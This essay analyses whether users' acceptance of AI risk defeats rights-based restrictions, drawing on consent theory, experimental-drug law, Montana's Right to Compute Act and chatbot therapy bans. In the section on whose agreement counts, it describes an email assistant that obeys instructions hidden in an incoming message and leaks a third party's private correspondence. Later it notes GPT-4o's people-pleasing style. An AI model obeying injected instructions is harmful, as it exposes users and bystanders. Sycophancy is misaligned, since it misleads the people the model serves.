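# When users accept the risk of an AI system, can rights still justify restricting it?

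## The argument from accepted risk and the terms needed to test it

Many people who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems know that these systems can harm people. Governments and companies still restrict some of them by forbidding certain uses, withholding a release or limiting access, sometimes against the wishes of users and of shareholders who profit from the product. Defenders of a restriction can appeal to rights, because a right protects its holder even when most people would prefer to set it aside. An obvious objection is that people who knowingly take a risk can no longer complain that it violates their rights.

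Spelled out, that reply is the argument from accepted risk:

1. The users of the system know that it is risky, and they accept the risk.
2. The shareholders of the company that provides it know this too, and they accept the risk.
3. An act does no wrong to a person who has agreed to it.
4. Only a wrong to somebody is a ground for restricting the system.
5. So there is no ground for restricting it.

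Steps 3 and 4 are close to a position defended by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he held that the only good reasons for a criminal prohibition are wrongful harm and wrongful offence to others, and that neither counts when the other person was willing. But Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and most restrictions on AI products are milder than a criminal ban. A reason too weak to justify sending someone to prison may be strong enough to justify a product recall, so using his view against every kind of restriction means extending it well beyond criminal law.

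The argument can fail in four ways. Users may accept a risk without validly consenting to it, for example by clicking past a warning they don't understand. The right at stake may be one its holder cannot give up. The system may also expose third parties, people who neither use nor provide it, to risk. Finally, usually most but not all users accept the risk, and their acceptance may not bind those who refuse.

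A failure at any of these points removes an objection to restriction but does not by itself give a reason to restrict. The type of failure also matters. If users misunderstand a risk, better information might solve the problem while leaving the product on sale, but if the risk falls on bystanders, informing users does not help them.

### Rights and the locked box

Most philosophers analyse rights with tools from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. The central one is the claim-right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), one person has a claim that another act in some way if and only if the other owes them a duty to do so. Because the duty is owed to the holder of the claim-right, breaching it wrongs that person. Some wrongs may have no particular victim, as when a rich man gives nothing to charity.

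Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), describes a person who keeps a drug in a locked box on the back porch. The box and the drug belong to the owner, so everyone else has a duty to the owner not to break in. If a neighbour asks for the drug and the owner says yes, the owner has waived the claim, and the neighbour does no wrong by opening the box. The waiver covers only that neighbour and that drug. No one else can waive the claim on the owner's behalf. Hohfeld calls this protection an immunity, and it means that the other people on the street could not remove the duty by voting, whatever the majority.

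Now suppose that the owner can't be reached, and that a child will die without the drug, which isn't available anywhere else nearby. Thomson thinks that rescuers may break the box. They infringe the owner's rights, because the owner had a right that they not break it, but they don't violate those rights, because a violation in her sense requires acting wrongly. A thief who broke the same box to sell the drug would violate them.

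The more stringent a right is, the more it takes to override it, and Thomson suggests that stringency varies with how much the holder values the thing the right covers. If the box and drug mean little to the owner, rescuers may take the drug even if the owner flatly refuses. If the owner values them immensely, and for no morally suspect reason, she thinks the rescuers must withdraw, though she has sympathy for the opposite view. In neither case may they kill the owner to save the child.

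Thomson argues that the rescuers infringed the owner's right, even though they did nothing wrong, because they must at least offer to pay some of the cost afterwards. She asks why they would have to if the owner had no right against the break-in. Her opponents, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls specificationists, hold that every right has built-in exceptions, so the owner only ever had a right against break-ins that no child's life depended on. They then have to explain the payment some other way. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, instead denies that a person who destroys property to save a life has to pay for it, and argues that the weight of legal authority is on his side. Thomson's own account of the payment also makes her argument harder to defend. She thinks the rescuers owe only enough to reduce the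 owner's loss to an equal share of the burden, and fairness could explain that without any right.

The distinction is useful however that dispute is resolved. It allows for a company that has good reason to expose people to some harm but owes them something afterwards, and for a restriction that infringes a willing user's rights but is sufficiently justified.

A side constraint, a term from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, is a tighter limit on what anyone may do to a person, one that does not lift merely because crossing it would do more good. Suppose a gang will smash five boxes down the road unless a passer-by smashes this one. Smashing it would leave fewer boxes broken and fewer rights infringed, but if the owner's right is a side constraint, the passer-by must leave the box alone. That verdict may seem fussy for boxes, but in Thomson's own version a villain will kill five people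 unless someone kills a man called Charles, and she agrees with Nozick that nobody may kill him. Adding up rights as if they were one more kind of benefit therefore gives the wrong answer.

Side constraints need not be absolute. Nozick left open whether they give way to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror", and Thomson complains that he is inconsistent about how stringent rights are. Whether the constraints can give way matters a lot for AI systems with very large expected benefits or harms.

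The owner of the box can waive the claim because property claims normally come with a power to waive them. Some rights seem to come without that power. The standard example is the right not to be enslaved, which most people think stays in force even if its holder signs it away. Whether non-waivable rights exist depends partly on what rights are for. On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, so a right the holder cannot waive is a contradiction. On the interest theory, a right serves its holder's interests, and people may be better off if they cannot bargain certain protections away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the slavery case as a difficulty for the will theory, and it is a serious one. A will theorist could still support a ban on slave contracts, but would have to defend it on grounds other than the would-be slave's right.

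Limits of this kind may also apply to harms other than physical injury. *Consent to Harm* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford volume on the ethics of consent, discusses whether violations of dignity are harms to which nobody can consent.

### Wanting, accepting and consenting

Demand for a product shows a preference, meaning what people want, though companies often cite it as evidence that users agree to the product's risks. The owner of the box might privately hope that somebody takes the drug away, but that hope changes nobody's duties until the owner says so.

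Acceptance goes further, because it is a willingness to bear a risk, shown by words, purchase or use. But accepting a risk is different from agreeing to the conduct that creates it. Someone who walks home through a dangerous street accepts a risk of robbery but has not given anyone permission to rob them. Similarly, a person who uses an AI product while suspecting that its maker cut corners on safety has accepted a risk, but may still have a complaint about what the maker did. The argument moves from acceptance in step 1 to agreement in step 3, so it works only if the two are the same.

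Step 3 requires valid consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes as consent that is sufficiently capacitated, informed and voluntary. The person must be competent to decide, know enough about the matter and be free to refuse. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* stresses that a competent person who chooses freely must also understand what she is authorising. Valid consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise violate a right.

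People disagree about what "sufficiently" requires. On a strict view, the person must actually understand the important facts, while a more lenient view requires only that the other side disclose them. The strict view could invalidate consent in much of ordinary medicine, where patients often sign forms they have not understood. The lenient view lets a company obtain consent with a document that it knows almost nobody reads. With a new AI system, even the developer may not know how likely a given failure is. I think most writers on consent would allow that a person can validly agree to a gamble with unknown odds, but only if that person understands that the odds are unknown.

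Hypothetical consent is agreement that people have not given but would give if they were informed and rational. It cannot replace actual consent, because consent is a power to permit something, and that power has no effect until someone uses it. A stranger who takes a car without asking does not have permission, even if the owner would have lent it. Likewise, people have not consented to an AI system's risks just because they would agree to them if they understood its benefits.

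Yet hypothetical consent does seem to matter when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, calls the notion puzzling for this reason and tries to resolve the puzzle by separating two things that people value as autonomy. One is sovereignty, having the final say over one's own affairs. The other is non-alienation, living in a way that fits one's own deep commitments. A surgeon who does what the patient would have wanted respects non-alienation even though the patient had no say. This distinction helps with the unconscious patient, but much less with people who are awake and could be asked.

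Thomson's box example supports the same caution. When the owner is away and the box is worth little, Thomson thinks rescuers could go ahead even if they knew the owner would refuse. The child's need therefore justifies the act, and assuming that the owner would agree adds nothing to the justification. That assumption matters only when the box is precious to the owner, and then the rescuers need some positive reason to believe the owner would agree.

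### No injury to the willing

Step 3 is the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means "to a willing person, no injury is done". It goes back to the Roman jurist Ulpian. In the English law of civil wrongs it is a complete defence, so a defendant who proves it owes the claimant nothing.

The defence is difficult to prove because the defendant must show that the claimant knew the nature and extent of the risk and also agreed, in words or by conduct, to give up any claim for damages. Knowledge alone is not enough, a rule lawyers express as *sciens non est volens* (knowing is not volunteering). The agreement also covers only certain risks. A boxer consents to punches and the injuries they usually cause, but not to being hit with an iron bar.

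Courts are wary of the defence where the claimant had little real choice. They seldom apply it to employees who continue dangerous work, because they may fear losing their jobs. Courts give rescuers similar protection. In *Baker v Hopkins*, a doctor died after climbing down a well full of fumes to help two workmen, and the court thought it unseemly to say that he had consented to the risk by acting bravely.

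The defence sometimes succeeds. In *Morris v Murray* (1990), a man flew in a light aircraft with a pilot he knew to be drunk, and the English Court of Appeal held that he had accepted the danger. British legislation rules out the defence when a passenger accepts a lift from a drunk car driver. Much the same reckless choice can therefore defeat a passenger's claim in an aircraft but not in a car, which suggests that lawmakers treat the defence as a rule they can set aside for policy reasons.

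The maxim is also too narrow to support step 3. It determines whether an injured person may recover damages. Whether the state may set a safety standard beforehand is a separate question, which leads to the dispute over paternalism, or interference with people for their own good. The maxim also does not apply to injuries to people who never agreed to the risk.

### Whose agreement counts

Suppose a large majority does agree. Thomson imagines a state of eleven people, one of whom will die without a certain drug. Eight of the others want to help and could supply the needed amount between them, but each would then have barely enough left. The remaining two have plenty and refuse to give any. Thomson is inclined to say the eight may take the drug from the two, though she calls the question a hard one. She reasons that the need is for life itself and the two could meet it with little sacrifice,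 so it has to be met and fairness requires sharing the burden. She admits she has "no very clear idea" how the size of the majority matters.

Her example suggests that the size of the majority matters very little. If the eight wanted a colour television instead, she would not let them take anything from the two, however large the majority. John Stuart Mill wrote of free expression that all mankind minus one would have no more right to silence that one person than he would have to silence them. Similarly, the number of people willing to use an AI system cannot override the rights of unwilling people. An urgent need that only the system can meet might override them, but then the argument has to rest on that need.

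Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, begins by identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it. One person can hold several of these roles, and some combinations are ethically suspect, most clearly when someone is exposed to a risk but neither benefits from it nor has a say in it.

Take an AI assistant that reads a person's email and sends replies. An attacker can hide instructions in an incoming message, and the assistant may obey them and forward private correspondence to a stranger. The roles then divide roughly like this:

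| Person | Decides on the risk | Benefits | Exposed to the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Yes, by installing the assistant | Yes | Yes |
| The provider's managers | Yes, by choosing the safeguards | Yes | Hardly |
| The provider's shareholders | Only indirectly | Yes | No, though they may lose money |
| A friend who once wrote to the user about an illness | No | Hardly | Yes |

The user can waive their own claim to privacy, and the shareholders can agree to lose their investment, which is all they have at stake. Neither agreement binds the friend, who may not even know that the assistant exists. It is less clear whether the friend has a right against the mere chance of a leak. Steigleder points out in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right against all risk from others would have entirely implausible consequences in a technological society. The friend might also object to being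 at the mercy of other people's choices, which philosophers call domination.

Consent therefore justifies a risk most strongly when the person who chooses the risk is the only one who bears it. For this reason, the report orders its nine cases from risks that fall on the user alone to risks that fall on everyone. The argument from accepted risk is strongest for an experimental drug or a companion chatbot, where a critic has to find a flaw in the consent or a right that consent cannot waive. Sexual deepfakes and driverless taxis put other people at risk. Superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, would expose all of humanity to risk, and people who refused that risk could not avoid it.

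## Experimental drugs, the right to compute and the user's claim to take a risk

A dying patient who has tried every approved drug has little to lose by trying an unapproved one. The drug might hasten death or make it more painful, but the disease will kill the patient anyway. If accepting a risk is ever enough to make a restriction wrong, it should be enough here, because the patient chooses the risk and bears nearly all of it.

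### The patients' case in court

The Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, an organisation of terminally ill patients and their supporters, made this claim against the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Ten judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the case in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007).

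Companies test new drugs on people in three main phases. Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 people and mostly checks whether the drug is safe enough for further testing. Phase II involves up to several hundred people and tests whether the drug works and what its common side effects are. Phase III can involve several thousand people. According to the Alliance, this testing takes nearly seven years for the average drug, which was longer than many of its members had to live. In 2003 it petitioned the FDA to let companies sell some drugs to terminally ill patients after Phase I.

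The FDA never answered the petition, but it had already rejected the idea in a letter. The agency wrote that most experimental cancer drugs are potentially lethal, and that making them widely available before anyone had reasonably assessed the risks would not help patients decide. The Alliance then sued and lost in the trial court, but in 2006 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the patients. In that first opinion, Judge Judith Rogers concluded that the Constitution protects access to a drug that has passed Phase I for a competent, informed, terminally ill adult who has no approved treatment left.

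The victory lasted less than seven months. In November 2006 the full court set aside the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case. In August 2007 it ruled against the patients by eight votes to two, as their co-plaintiff, the Washington Legal Foundation, reported in *Court Denies Terminally Ill Patients Access to Experimental Drugs* (2007). Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented in 2006, wrote for the majority, and Rogers now dissented.

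For American courts to strongly protect a liberty that the Constitution does not list, that liberty must be deeply rooted in the country's history and tradition. Griffith found no tradition of access to unproven drugs. Legislatures had regulated drugs since a Virginia act of 1736. When the Alliance pointed out that Congress had required proof of effectiveness only since 1962, Griffith replied that the law also barred these drugs on safety grounds and that passing Phase I does not prove a drug safe. For example, researchers linked the heart drug milrinone to a 28 per cent increase in deaths only after larger trials.

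The Alliance also appealed to self-defence. It argued that if someone under attack may fight back even when this makes serious injury more likely, a cancer patient should be allowed to take a similar risk with an experimental drug. Griffith answered that self-defence covers reasonable and necessary force, and nobody can know that an untested drug is necessary. Only about 5 per cent of cancer drugs that enter trials win approval. He thought the patients were asking for a right to take any level of risk.

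Once the court decided that no fundamental right was at stake, the patients had to show that the FDA's policy had no rational connection to a legitimate purpose. Hardly any challenge succeeds under that test, and this one failed. Griffith added that the patients could still take their case to Congress.

Rogers thought the majority had misidentified the right at stake. SCOTUSblog reported that the two sides disagreed about whether the case concerned access to drugs not yet found safe or a right to save one's own life. Rogers also accused the majority of confusing what is necessary with what is sufficient. A driver heading for a cliff needs to brake, even if braking might not stop the car in time. She wanted the case to go back to the trial court, where the FDA would have to prove that a compelling interest justified its policy. She would not have ordered the FDA to release the drugs.

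Rogers seems right about necessity. The 5 per cent figure shows that the drugs are unlikely to work, but one may still be a patient's only chance. The ruling also does little to settle whether patients have a moral right to take the risk, since a moral right doesn't depend on what Virginia's legislators did in 1736. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008, so the ruling stands.

### What the Right to Try Act changed

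In May 2018 President Trump signed the Right to Try Act, which lets some patients take unapproved drugs outside clinical trials without asking the FDA. According to the FDA's guidance page *Right to Try*, patients qualify only if they have a life-threatening condition, have tried all approved treatments and cannot join a trial, and a drug does not qualify if the FDA has halted its trials.

Patients have hardly used the Right to Try Act. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. Companies must tell the FDA how many patients they treat, but the agency doesn't publish that number. Trump has repeatedly claimed that the Act saved thousands of lives. FactCheck.org asked the White House for evidence and got none (*No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, 2026). Even Jeffrey Singer, who supported the Act, admits in the Cato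 Institute's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* that it has delivered much less than promised.

One reason is that patients already had another route. Under the FDA's expanded access programme, a doctor can request an unapproved drug for a single patient. The agency approved 17,806 of 17,964 such requests, or about 99 per cent, in fiscal years 2019 to 2023. Companies may refuse under either route, and a former FDA official told FactCheck.org that they refuse far more often than the agency does.

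The Act lifts one prohibition but gives the patient no claim-right against the company that owns the drug. A right to take a risk is therefore of little use to someone who cannot get the product. Similarly, a user's right to run a dangerous AI system would not oblige its developer to provide it.

The low numbers suggest that FDA permission was no longer the main obstacle by 2018, at least for patients whose doctors knew about expanded access. Singer and some critics of the Act agree that publicity about the Act made expanded access better known. The low numbers do not show that patients were wrong to want the choice.

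### Flanigan's right to self-medicate

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan goes much further than the Alliance did. In her 2017 book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, she defends a right to buy and use unapproved drugs, and prescription drugs without a prescription, whether or not the buyer is dying. She summarises the argument in *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (Cato Unbound, 2017).

Flanigan starts from informed consent. A competent patient may refuse a life-saving operation, and the doctor must accept the refusal even if it is foolish. She gives three reasons for this rule. Respecting patients' choices probably leads to better health overall, because patients trust doctors who cannot override them. Patients usually know better than doctors what is good for their lives as a whole. Most importantly, people have rights over their own bodies, even when they choose badly. She argues that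 all three apply equally to a patient who wants to take a drug.

Her second reason relies on the difference between measuring a risk and deciding whether it is worth taking. Medical experts can estimate how often a drug damages the liver, but they are not experts in what a particular person values, which determines whether an extra year of work or a better memory is worth that risk. Christina Sandefur makes the same point in *Tear Up the Permission Slip* (Cato Unbound, 2017), where she asks whether officials or patients should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

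Flanigan would keep the FDA as an adviser. It would certify drugs and publish their risks, but it could not stop a competent adult from buying an uncertified one. Pharmacists could keep some drugs behind the counter and check that a buyer is competent. Roberts (2020), in *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, objects that she does not explain clearly how such safeguards would work in practice.

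Flanigan also answers regulators who say they only restrict sellers. A law that forbade anyone to provide abortions would restrict the right to end a pregnancy, even if pregnant women faced no punishment. Likewise, a ban on selling a drug restricts the people who want to take it. Governments mostly regulate AI by regulating the companies that offer it. If Flanigan is right, a rule that applies only to a company can still infringe the rights of its users.

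The case for self-medication probably has to rest mainly on the rights argument. *Pharmaceutical Freedom* also defends a constitutional protection for self-medication, which would prevent voters from deciding the matter. *Is Visiting the Pharmacy Like Voting at the Poll?* (2022) objects that Flanigan treats people as competent when they buy drugs and incompetent when they vote, and concludes that her case depends entirely on the rights-based argument.

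### Whether consent to treatment extends to access

A critic of Flanigan can accept informed consent but deny that it extends to buying drugs. *On Flanigan's Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2022) argues that this position is coherent, and Griffith had already given a legal version of it. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient commits battery, while a regulator who keeps a drug off the market does not touch anybody. That difference is a good reason to think the right to refuse treatment is stronger than the right of access. But it doesn't show that the right of access has no weight, because the state is still threatening to punish a willing seller.

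Another reply is that drug regulation makes informed consent possible. Alison Bateman-House, a bioethicist, points out in Cato Unbound's *Don't Let Medical Autonomy Become Abandonment* (2017) that doctors often switch a patient to a new antidepressant without explaining its risks or the alternatives. Flanigan's scheme relies on the same hurried professionals to inform people who may never ask them. The problem is worse with a new drug, because nobody has the information until somebody runs the trials. A company that could sell its drug after Phase I would have less reason to pay for a large study that might show the drug doesn't work.

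This reply is strong for someone with a mild illness and several approved options, but weaker for the members of the Abigail Alliance, because a dying patient who knows the odds are unknown can still validly agree to take the risk. The FDA was right in its letter that better data would help patients decide, but for many of them the data would have come too late.

Early access might also prevent the trials. Researchers often find out whether a drug works by comparing patients who get it with patients who don't. If everyone can buy the drug, few people will agree to a trial that might put them in the group without it, and later patients may never learn whether it helps. These later patients are third parties, and a dying patient cannot consent on their behalf.

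But this argument supports conditions on early access better than it supports a ban. At the time of the lawsuit, one of the FDA's early-access programmes required a controlled trial to be under way already and the company to be actively seeking approval. The Right to Try Act excludes anyone who can join a trial. Such conditions let some patients take the risk while protecting the research. Companies have supplied too few drugs under the Act to show how much damage wider access would do.

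Flanigan argues that patients can consent to the dangers of a drug, but no one consents to the dangers of regulation, such as dying while a good drug waits for approval. In *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, a review of her book, Anomaly suggests that critics could defend a rule that benefits most people most of the time, because everyone would have had reason to agree to it in advance. This defense relies on hypothetical consent, which cannot replace actual consent. But Flanigan's point also applies to her own proposal, since nobody has individually consented to the dangers of an unregulated drug market either.

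According to Anomaly, she would still regulate antibiotics and require vaccination, because people who misuse antibiotics or refuse vaccines can expose others to deadly infections without their consent. He compares this to firing bullets into the air over London to celebrate New Year. In Cato Unbound's *Often, Doctor Knows Best* (2017), Craig Klugman argues against her that some drugs need a gatekeeper because they harm other people as well as the user.

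### Montana's right to compute

Rogers's view that the government should have to justify its restriction lost, but Montana has adopted something close to it for computers. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* on 16 April 2025, and MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes it as the first law of its kind in the country.

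The Act covers state and local restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes. That term includes hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. The main provision, codified as *Right to compute* (Montana Legislature, 2025), requires restrictions that infringe citizens' rights to property and free expression to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState reads this as strict scrutiny, the toughest test American courts apply.

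A compelling interest, in the Act's definition, is one of the highest order in protecting the public, which the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Legislators gave four examples, without meaning them as a complete list:

- making sure that an AI-controlled critical infrastructure facility develops a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
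- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing nuisances, in the legal sense, from data centres.

An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature would have let the state restrict AI only for reasons of "public health or safety". It would also have required anyone running critical infrastructure with AI to be able to switch the AI off. The final version allows a wider range of reasons and drops the shutdown requirement. It requires operators of such infrastructure to have a reasonable risk management policy, but they may write it after they have deployed the system.

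The Act has two large limits. It does not change federal law, so it gives a patient in Montana no new right against the FDA. It is also an ordinary statute, so it cannot protect users from a majority that later votes to repeal it or make an exception. The Abigail Alliance, by contrast, wanted a right that Congress could not remove by legislation.

### An AI system that prescribes without a doctor

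Suppose a company offers Montanans an AI system that diagnoses illnesses and prescribes drugs without a doctor, and the state forbids it. Suppose also that federal law allows the system and, for now, that it prescribes only drugs whose side effects affect only the patient who takes them.

The state's lawyers would probably argue first that the Act doesn't apply, because it protects only lawful purposes and prescribing without a medical licence may already be a crime. But if that argument always worked, the right would protect nothing, since the state could avoid the test by making a use illegal first. A better argument is that diagnosis differs from prescription. When the system tells a patient what is wrong, it produces information, and banning this comes close to restricting free expression. A prescription, however, authorises a pharmacist to hand over a drug. The state could let the system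 run and tell pharmacists not to honour its prescriptions. A court might well decide that such a rule doesn't restrict computing at all.

If the Act does apply, the state must name a compelling interest, most obviously patient safety. But the definition of a compelling interest refers to protecting the public, and none of the four examples concerns an informed adult who risks only their own health. The state has a stronger case if the company exaggerates the system's accuracy, because the company is then deceiving patients. Protecting people from choices they do not understand is soft paternalism, which is easier to defend than overriding choices they do understand.

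Next, the state must show that its rule is necessary. It would need evidence that the system makes serious mistakes, and it would have to compare the system with what patients would otherwise get. Depending on the patient, that could be a good doctor, a three-month wait or no treatment. A system that is somewhat worse than a doctor could still be much better than no treatment.

The choice of legal test may decide the result here. If nobody yet knows how often the system errs, the state will struggle to show that a ban is necessary, as Montana's approach requires. Under the test that Griffith applied, the state would have a stronger case, because unknown risk is a rational reason for caution. Montana's approach therefore suits technologies whose dangers are modest and easy to discover through use much better than those whose first serious failure could be a disaster.

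A total ban would also be hard to defend as narrowly tailored. The state could require the company to publish error rates, check that users are competent adults, or get a doctor's approval for the most dangerous drugs. It could also use Flanigan's behind-the-counter pharmacist. If one of these measures would remove most of the danger, the ban goes too far. So when only an informed patient is at risk, the user should usually win a challenge to a ban, though not to every safeguard.

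Suppose the system also prescribes antibiotics, often for colds and other viral infections, which antibiotics cannot cure. Each unnecessary course gives resistant bacteria a chance to multiply and spread. Someone who has never used the system may later catch an infection that the usual drugs no longer treat. The patient cannot consent to that risk on the other person's behalf, and even Flanigan would allow the state to intervene. Protecting the public from untreatable infections is also clearly a compelling government interest.

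The state still has to show that its rule is necessary, and the comparison with doctors matters even more here. Doctors also prescribe antibiotics to people who don't need them. If the system did so less often, banning it could send patients back to doctors and make resistance worse. So the state would need figures on how often the system prescribes antibiotics unnecessarily, and could not rely on the general fact that resistance is dangerous. It would not have to trace any particular infection to a particular user, because the case for the rule rests on the combined effect of thousands of unnecessary prescriptions, each of which adds very little to anyone's risk.

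Tailoring then limits what the state may forbid. The danger to others comes from antibiotics, so it does not justify stopping the system from prescribing blood pressure pills. The state might require a laboratory test or a doctor's signature before the system prescribes an antibiotic. Bateman-House describes the same principle in public health, where officials confine a tuberculosis patient to hospital only after less burdensome measures have failed. If the company evaded the signature rule, or the rule did not reduce unnecessary prescriptions, Montana could bar the system from prescribing antibiotics altogether but allow the rest of the service.

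## Therapy and companion chatbots restricted for the user's own sake

The usual reason for restricting AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or lover, is the user's own good, as it is for experimental drugs sought by dying patients. The two cases are similar except in where the user's desire comes from. A dying patient already wants to live before anyone offers the drug, while someone who talks to a companion for hours each day may want it largely because of the hours already spent with it.

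Three restrictions took therapy or companion chatbots away from adults who wanted them. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model with a devoted following, from ChatGPT in February 2026. New Chinese rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026, and the country's biggest chatbot companies shut down their companion features.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, a rule philosophers call the harm principle. Others may plead with a man who is ruining his life, but they may not force him to stop for his own good.

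Mill allowed some interference. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Once warned, he may cross if he likes. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious and anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thought.

Feinberg built a general theory, soft paternalism, on cases like this one. It allows the state to stop people from harming themselves when their choice is not voluntary enough, or to delay them until it can check. The more serious, likely and irreversible the harm, the more informed and deliberate the choice has to be. An impulsive decision to chat with a bot for an evening easily meets this standard, but an impulsive decision to stop taking medication because the bot suggested it probably does not.

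Hard paternalism permits interference even with informed, voluntary choices. The philosopher Sarah Conly defends it in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that people are systematically bad at choosing the means to their own ends. Most smokers want a long and healthy life but smoke anyway. A ban on cigarettes would help them get what they want, so Conly would support one if it worked and did more good than harm.

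Her argument is persuasive for seat belts because almost everyone cares more about surviving a crash than about the discomfort of wearing a belt. It is less persuasive for chatbots because a regulator can measure how many users become dependent but has no special knowledge of what an evening's conversation is worth to a lonely person. Flanigan made the same point about drugs. A hard paternalist therefore needs good evidence that a chatbot does most of its users more harm than good by their own standards.

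### Illinois and the therapist that nobody may agree to

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions on its own. Whoever provides the therapy can be fined up to $10,000 per violation, but the user commits no offence.

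The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers "while respecting individual choice". In Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*, Mario Treto, who heads the state agency that enforces the Act, contrasted qualified professionals with "computer programs that pull information from all corners of the internet".

The Act defines consent unusually strictly. An agreement must be informed, specific, voluntary, written and revocable. Accepting general terms of use, closing a pop-up or agreeing because of deception does not count. Many technology companies would struggle to show that their users had consented in this sense. But the definition applies only when a therapist wants AI to help with the records of a recorded or transcribed session. A client who meets every part of it still cannot agree to be treated by the AI, so Illinois in effect treats the protection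 of a licensed therapist as one that clients cannot waive.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A priest with no clinical training may therefore counsel a depressed parishioner, but a chatbot that has done well in a clinical trial may not. The exceptions also make the Act's scope unclear. It defines therapy as any service provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, which could include a companion chatbot that comforts lonely people. But a company that avoids the word "therapy" has a decent argument that its product is not therapy.

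The Illinois legislature passed the bill unanimously, according to Open Minds. Slingshot AI, whose app Ash offers mental health support, blocked users in the state and urged them to write to their legislators. The company complained that the law stopped apps designed for therapy but not general chatbots. By November 2026, Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont also had bans, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

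### Evidence of benefit and harm

A few months before the governor signed the Illinois law, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot the college had developed. They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 participants Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

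After four weeks, depression scores on a 27-point scale had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group. The average Therabot user improved more than the average person who waited, by about 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression, about 0.8 for anxiety, and 0.63 to 0.82 for concerns about weight and eating. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large.

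The comparison favours Therabot because people on a waiting list get no treatment, and the trial cannot show how Therabot compares with a human therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The trial therefore supports a specialised chatbot supervised by people, but provides little evidence about unsupervised companion apps.

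OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the best-known trial of emotional reliance, also in 2025. Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

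Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but also slightly less dependent. More worryingly, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse on all four measures. However, the researchers did not randomise the time, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use the chatbot heavily. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

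In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share, probably including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI produced these figures using its own detection methods. They do not show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal, since many people have such thoughts anyway and some will mention them to a chatbot. But they do show that a chatbot used this widely has conversations with a very large number of people in a state that Mill would have counted as an exception.

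A ban on all AI therapy is hard to defend on this evidence, at least to someone who shares Conly's view that the benefits must outweigh the drawbacks. Illinois forbids the kind of product with the clearest evidence of benefit, and its law may not cover the general chatbot on which the finding about dependence is based.

### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users objected so strongly that the company soon brought it back for paying subscribers. Some users had grown attached to the model. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) says it was known for a "complacent, people-pleasing communication style". On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model again on 13 February. TechRadar reported that this also angered the model's fans.

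OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models now offered the warmth and creativity people had liked, and because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. It did not say that it was protecting anyone. The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates demand, because people on the free plan could not choose the model. Given the size of ChatGPT, it may also represent several hundred thousand people.

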